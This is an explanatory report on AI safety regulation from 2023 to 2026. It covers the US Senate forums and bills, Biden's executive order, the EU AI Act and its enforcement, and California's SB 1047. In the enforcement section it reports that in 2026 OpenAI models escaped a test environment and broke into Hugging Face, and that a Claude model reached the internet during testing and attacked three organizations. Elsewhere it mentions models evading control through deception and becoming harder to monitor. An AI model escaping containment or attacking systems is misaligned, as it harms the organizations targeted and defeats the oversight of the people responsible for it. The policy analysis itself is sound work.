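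The first guest list included Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, along with union and civil rights leaders. More than 65 senators came. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that the organizers shut out the press and did not let senators ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected a "nothingburger" but had learned a lot.

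Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. This committed them to little, since "a role" could mean anything from a licensing agency to a label on synthetic images. They disagreed about whether to create a new agency or rely on existing bodies such as NIST. Miller found wide agreement that Congress was not yet ready to draft detailed legislation.

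The eighth forum, on December 6, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Its 17 guests included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both of whom had testified alongside Amodei in July. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any of it. Other late forums drew similarly small numbers, so the turnout is weak evidence that senators were avoiding this subject.

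Schumer began by giving each guest 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", their probabilities that AGI would end in disaster or go well. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could escape control, gave a figure in double digits. He thought the exact number hardly mattered, because even the odds of Russian roulette would be unacceptable. In his five-page written evidence, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he had argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Russell rejected the question. He told Miller that whether AI ends in doom "is not a probability, it's a decision problem", since people were choosing the outcome rather than predicting it.

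Several guests answered zero. Russell said they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter, and he was surprised that the senators had invited them. This does not prove that they answered in bad faith, because people who think AI is safe are also more likely to invest in it. Anthropic and OpenAI also had money at stake, yet their chief executives had both signed the extinction statement in May.

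Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was skeptical of the risk but did not put a number on it. She grouped it with other unproven hypotheticals, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator. In her written evidence, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims. Russell replied to the skeptics that people could fairly dismiss the risk if they knew how to keep such an AI system under control, but that nobody in the room had claimed to know how.

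Schumer opened the session by asking what guardrails, "if any", the country needed, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of AGI (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) he was firmer, listing as a point of agreement that "we must create and enforce guardrails" to prevent a race to the bottom. He also called for faster research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Young told reporters that the Senate needed "a methodology for measuring the different risk levels" (*'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, Washington Examiner). Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in.

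### The $32 billion report

The four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page report titled *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to at least $32 billion per year as soon as possible, a level that an earlier national commission had proposed. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, described the sum as spread over three years, but the figure in the report is annual.

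On safety, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". They left government's part to the Senate's committees, which they asked to:

- consider rules based on what AI systems can do, with substitute measures where tests fall short;
- work out what circumstances would justify *requiring* an evaluation before a model's release;
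- define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how much danger it posed, and then develop a policy to match;
- develop a framework for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it.

The report supported work on testing methods and auditing standards, which related to two of Altman's three requests from the year before. It did not recommend the third, a licensing agency. It also left open whether the law should require tests before release, a requirement Amodei had requested.

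The senators wrote that they held back because AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction and they meant to complement the committees' work. They also cited a "significant level of uncertainty" about whether general-purpose systems would become AGI, the lack of agreement on what the term meant, and the need for any rules to allow for continued American innovation. The point about uncertainty had some merit, since Amodei himself had testified that nobody yet knew how to test these systems well, and the report did recommend money for testing at NIST. But the senators could have required developers to disclose their plans and test results without first determining how likely AGI was.

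The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, warned in *Vision into Action* that leaving policy to the committees could delay a law until it was too late to help. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". In *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), the law firm Mintz thought comprehensive legislation unlikely in that Congress, and none passed. Two years later, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that there had been "little follow up".

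### The bills

Members of Congress introduced bills, but those that advanced would have required little of frontier developers. In July 2023, Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, proposed that the health department assess whether AI could help someone create a biological weapon. The four hosts' Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, from October 2023, would have ordered several studies and set up rewards for people who found flaws in AI systems.

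In November 2023, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Its requirements depended on how an AI system was used. Companies that used AI for important decisions, such as those about housing, jobs or credit, would have had to file transparency reports. For "critical-impact" uses, such as running critical infrastructure, companies would have had to assess risks and certify that they met federal standards. A model's ability to help design a pathogen would not by itself have brought the laboratory training it under the strictest rules.

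The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Thune and Klobuchar bill on July 31, 2024. It also approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established in law the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Commerce Department had created within NIST. The institute would have worked with developers on voluntary standards. The full Senate did not vote on either bill.

The bill closest to the developers' requests came in the last weeks of the Congress. On December 19, 2024, Mitt Romney, a retiring Utah Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models before release for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. It lapsed when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025. By then, none of the bills that addressed catastrophic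 misuse or would have placed safety duties on frontier developers had become law.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden had meanwhile acted without Congress. In *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order he signed on October 30, 2023, he gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. The term covered large, general-purpose models that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples closely match the developers' warnings: a model that made it much easier for non-experts to create biological or nuclear weapons, one that enabled powerful cyberattacks, or one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous abilities.

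Developers had to report three things:

1. their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
2. who held the model weights, and how securely;
3. the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response.

Until Commerce defined its own technical conditions, the order applied this duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so the threshold was set for the next generation of models. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in under 12 days.

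The order did not require a license, so a developer could report an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, developers had to report only the red-team tests they had chosen to run. The order made only some of the July commitments mandatory, although Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described it as codifying them. The order's effect was close to that of registration, the weaker option in Altman's written testimony.

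The legal basis helps explain the limit. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents use to secure supplies for national defense and that Trump had used for medical goods during the COVID-19 pandemic. One section lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of American industry. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that the government needed to know what the leading models could do because makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and security software were adopting AI. That argument supported collecting information, but requiring approval before a model could go on sale would have needed some other authority, most likely a new law.

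The duty took effect. In January 2024 the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the administration had used the Act to compel reports and that companies "now must share this information". Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called the method a survey, according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule that September and took comments until October 11, but never issued a final version.

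Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) canceled it along with 77 other actions. Its opening section gives reasons related to diversity programs, borders and climate policy, and does not mention AI. On January 23, Trump signed a separate AI order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation, and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new goal of "global AI dominance".

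The reporting duty had lasted about a year, and Congress had passed nothing to replace it. The AI Safety Institute survived, and Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but no federal law required developers to give it models to test. The companies' promises of July 2023 also remained, and the regulations that were supposed to supersede them had still not been adopted.

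## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union (EU) passed a binding law in those two years, but had started drafting it before the warnings of 2023. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on a text. The Commission published its AI proposal in April 2021, planning to regulate AI by use. The proposal would ban a few uses and set requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The first draft left out general-purpose models, which have no single use, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

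### OpenAI's lobbying and the Parliament's text

Officials and legislators were discussing general-purpose systems by mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and OpenAI was trying to limit how far they regulated them. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on Commission records that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

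That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. The company argued that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It made three main requests:

- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have put text and image generators in the high-risk class if people could mistake their output for authentic human work.
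- Companies should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons, without first going through a long official assessment.
- Some uses in education and employment should escape the high-risk label, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on June 14, 2023. The position omitted the amendment that OpenAI had opposed, along with earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It instead created a category for "foundation models", whose developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. The changes came after OpenAI's requests, but the records don't establish how much the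 requests mattered, since Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to lighten the burden on developers of general-purpose systems.

In May 2023, the same month he asked US senators for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon backed down, saying the company had no plans to leave. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation but refused when they offered to make its own safety practices a legal minimum.

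Altman's two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because OpenAI's white paper dealt with the systems of 2022 and he had told the Senate that he wanted licensing for much more capable ones. But in the documents that Perrigo described, OpenAI tried to narrow the rules for existing systems and did not suggest stricter ones for the dangerous systems it expected to build.

### The November dispute

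In the autumn of 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council worked toward a tiered scheme that would place the heaviest duties on the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, opposed it. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, and argued that the law should govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

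France and Germany had their own AI companies to consider, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which trained general-purpose models and hoped to compete with American developers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, campaigned against strict rules for such models.

The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" would have safety duties. The three governments got their code of practice, but as a way to comply with a law enforceable by fines. The Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

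### How far the warnings influenced the text

General-purpose models were already on the EU's agenda before the developers' warnings of 2023. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release and months before the pause letter, the Council agreed that some high-risk rules should extend to general-purpose systems. The legal commentary on the Act links their inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI, a simpler explanation than fear of extinction.

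There is better evidence that the warnings affected which dangers the law covers. In April 2023, a dozen members of the Parliament, including its lead negotiators on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, replied to the pause letter with their own. They found parts of the pause letter too alarming but agreed with its core message and promised rules for very powerful AI within the Act. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read the extinction statement to the Parliament.

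The final law also includes a recital on the dangers of the most capable models. Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't create duties. This one mentions help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Self-copying was the example Altman had given the Senate of something to test for. The recital's wording closely follows a voluntary code that the G7 group of wealthy democracies adopted in October 2023, so the developers' concerns probably reached the Act partly through diplomats.

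This evidence is circumstantial, but the text did change between June and December. The Parliament's June version concentrated on health, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. By December, the negotiators had added a tier of duties that makes most sense as a response to the kinds of catastrophe the developers were describing.

### What frontier developers must do

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. This definition includes catastrophic risk but is broader. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offense among the dangers that developers must address.

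The law presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order and about half the outside estimates for GPT-4's training, so the EU rules would cover models of a kind already on sale. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and that the Commission can revise the criteria as technology changes.

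The developer of such a model must notify the Commission. European Union's *Article 55* then adds four duties:

1. *Evaluation.* The developer must test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing, and must document the results.
2. *Risk mitigation.* It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
3. *Incident reporting.* It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".
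4. *Security.* It must protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

These duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. They took effect on August 2, 2025, though developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2, 2027. The Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

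The Act goes further than anything Congress seriously considered, but it does not require developers to get a license, as Altman proposed in 2023. Amodei wanted models to pass official tests before release, whereas the Act has developers run the tests themselves and does not require an official to approve the results. The Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, but only after finding a problem. These powers are close to Altman's idea that an agency could take a license away.

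### Who signed the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or which risks are too great. Independent experts filled in these details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 letters warning of AI risk, chaired the group that worked on technical measures against systemic risk.

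The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter asks companies to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, to test for loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction, and to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge the remaining risk acceptable. It also sets deadlines that define "undue delay" in reporting incidents. For example, a company has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

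OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta did not sign any of it, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

The split over the Code roughly follows what the companies' leaders had said about extinction. Musk had warned of catastrophe for a decade and accepted only the Code's safety rules, while no Meta leader had signed the 2023 statement. But concerns about copyright and cost may explain the split as much as beliefs about risk do, and Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code although neither had been a prominent source of warnings. A company that refuses the Code is still bound by the law, and under Article 55 it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

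### What the 2026 amendment postponed

A week before the Code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years. They wanted the delay to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and the obligations for general-purpose models began on time.

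The companies later got half of what they had asked for. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The AI part entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Its new dates for high-risk systems, listed in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), took effect just before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

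| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for new models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
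| Ban on systems that generate nonconsensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The delay therefore helped companies that use AI in areas such as hiring or medical devices, but it did not change the catastrophic-risk duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during negotiations that the bill's delays did not directly affect powers over general-purpose models. The amendment also strengthened the AI Office by giving it exclusive oversight of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model is one example.

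### The first months of enforcement

In the year before its powers began, the AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it still prefers to start with them. It has few staff for more aggressive measures. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its model evaluation unit at 36. Lawfare reported that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

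The first serious case arose before the AI Office's powers took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from "a corporate blog post". He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

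The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the extra questions about Article 55 that went to developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop "humans or AI" from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

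Officials' language hardened over the following weeks. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the breaches, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission was pressing both companies for more information. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, and it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

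On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Act has reached the fifth step of the scale, a duty in force, but the Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer under it.

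A fine over the summer's breaches would face a legal obstacle because both happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that the law therefore does not cover the tests. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if the duty began only at release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

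The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market when its developer uses it in its own systems. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that uses an unreleased frontier model for its daily work may therefore have duties under the Act that it would not have while merely testing the model.

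Critics also worry about how much the Office has to trust developers. In an open letter to EU leaders, three research and policy groups, joined by Stuart Russell and two members of the Parliament, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they proposed that the EU build the capacity to check those declarations itself, including how much computing power a company has used and what its safety tests found.

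## California's vetoed safety bill of 2024

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and in 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill that would have given them legal duties to prevent catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). It was the first bill passed by an American legislature to respond to developers' warnings with duties that a court could enforce against them.

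The bill drew directly on the warnings of 2023. One of its three sponsoring groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is affiliated with the nonprofit that published the extinction statement. In a June 2024 analysis of the bill, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted that statement and the pause letter, and named Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Musk among the signers. They called the bill's requirements the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect of the industry.

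### What the bill required

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The computation threshold matches the one in Biden's executive order. Committee staff wrote in June that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computation.

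The bill's term for catastrophe was "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
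- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The third item covers loss of control. The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. *Before training.* The developer had to secure the model against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut down promptly both the training and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests and safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy.
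2. *Before release.* It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.
3. *Afterwards.* It had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, file an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

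The duties in the second step also applied before a company used a model internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. The bill therefore explicitly covered unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act addresses less clearly.

Under the bill, the attorney general could sue a developer for damages or ask a court to order it to stop. The bill also set civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the threshold, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how good its protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols.

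In 2023, Altman had requested independent audits and a licensing agency. SB 1047 would have required the audits but not created the agency. In a letter to a member of Congress, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener described licensing as "overly invasive" and noted that Altman had recommended it. The bill came closer to Amodei's request for compulsory testing, although developers would have run the tests themselves and been the first to judge the results.

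### The "right to warn"

In early June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They listed dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, and wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Committee staff put this passage at the top of their analysis of SB 1047.

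The signers asked the companies to stop using contracts to forbid criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, to allow open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to any law.

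The Assembly committee soon recommended stronger whistleblower protections, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, and Wiener expanded that part of the bill. Under the final text, employees could go to the attorney general or the labor commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe their company was breaking the rules. They could also report any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even one too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Developers had to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who had complained. The letter probably influenced these clauses, as did press reports that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising not to criticize it and giving up valuable stock options. OpenAI said it had dropped those terms.

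One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI, where he worked on governance. He told reporters that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the required approval, and that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The bill probably would not have prevented it, because even GPT-4 fell well short of the computing threshold for the testing duties. The whistleblower clause might have applied, but only if an employee had reason to fear a critical harm.

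### The August amendments

Anthropic had the most visible influence on the final text. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to penalize a company for an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to write them into law. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft, and applying it to a first product still exposed many ambiguities. It proposed that the law require companies to publish a plan and be honest about it, and hold them liable if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe.

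Wiener accepted part of this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The main ones were these:

| Subject | Before the amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard a developer had to meet | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Civil penalties | Possible without harm | Only after harm, or for an imminent threat |
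| False statements about compliance | Perjury, a crime | No new criminal liability |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a board of nine |
| Safety plans and audit reports | Sent to the new division | Redacted copies published, full copies open to the attorney general |

The change to penalties weakened the bill most. A developer that skipped its tests but caused no harm would have faced at most a court order, not a fine. Liability after the event is also a poor deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The committee's June version would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain an accredited auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The final bill started audits two years earlier but let developers release a model regardless of the result.

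Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety plans, auditors would have to follow binding rules, and the exception for public information would no longer cover material that only a specialist could find and use. Wiener also kept several provisions that Anthropic had wanted to remove or relax, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which the company would have extended to 15 days.

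### Where the companies stood

In an August 21 letter from Amodei to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". This was not a formal endorsement, but no other leading developer that had written to legislators about the bill was as favorable. Amodei repeated his forecast that serious misuse could be possible soon, perhaps within one to three years, but his position on regulation had shifted since his 2023 Senate testimony. He had then asked for tests that a model would have to pass before release. A year later, his company thought it was too early for a state to decide what a safety plan should contain.

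OpenAI came out against the bill the same day. In a letter to Wiener, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the company supported the goal of safe development but that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models (OpenAI (2024)). He warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That was nearly right, though Kwon did object to enforcement by state bodies. He did not dispute the bill's requirements for testing, a shutdown capability or audits.

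Altman had always asked for national regulation, so opposing a state law did not contradict his testimony. But the three bills in Congress that Kwon said OpenAI supported would not have set safety requirements for its models. One would have given legal backing to the AI Safety Institute and its voluntary standards, and the other two dealt with research resources and education. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that legislators were considering an actual bill.

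Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to LAist. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had signed the extinction statement. The laboratory also had a safety framework similar in spirit to the protocol the bill would have required.

Meta's opposition was more consistent with its record, since none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement. It was also the large American company with the most at stake in freely downloadable models. Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, complained to Wiener of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Established tests were lacking, as Amodei had told the Senate. When a member of Congress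 raised the same objection, Wiener pointed to draft federal guidance and to the testing that leading companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for complete standards.

Musk supported the bill, posting on August 26 that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. He said he had advocated regulating AI for more than 20 years. This matched what he had told the governors in 2017. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and had reasons to want it constrained, but the bill would have applied equally to his company, xAI, once it trained a large enough model.

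### The case against the bill

Open-source developers raised the objection that was hardest to answer. They publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and alter it, and they cannot take it back afterwards. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support open development, asked Wiener to change the bill so that it would not harm their community. Meta argued that companies would stop releasing models openly if the law held them responsible for what strangers did with those models.

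Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to copies that a developer still controlled. Responsibility also passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on *fine-tuning* a covered model, or training it further on new data. But committee staff saw a problem. GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that about 200,000, one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behavior. Somebody could therefore remove a model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, and the original developer would still have to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety in that case. Supporters of the bill saw this as a reason for caution before publishing a very powerful model.

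Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six open models already came from China.

Other opponents said the dangers were speculative. "These harms are theoretical," the trade group NetChoice (2024) wrote, because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticized the bill for "addressing hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. In his reply, Wiener cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of the threat from biological and other weapons. He also listed bills on deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions among some 30 AI measures still before the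 legislature, so in Sacramento, at least, work on catastrophic risk had not crowded out work on present harms.

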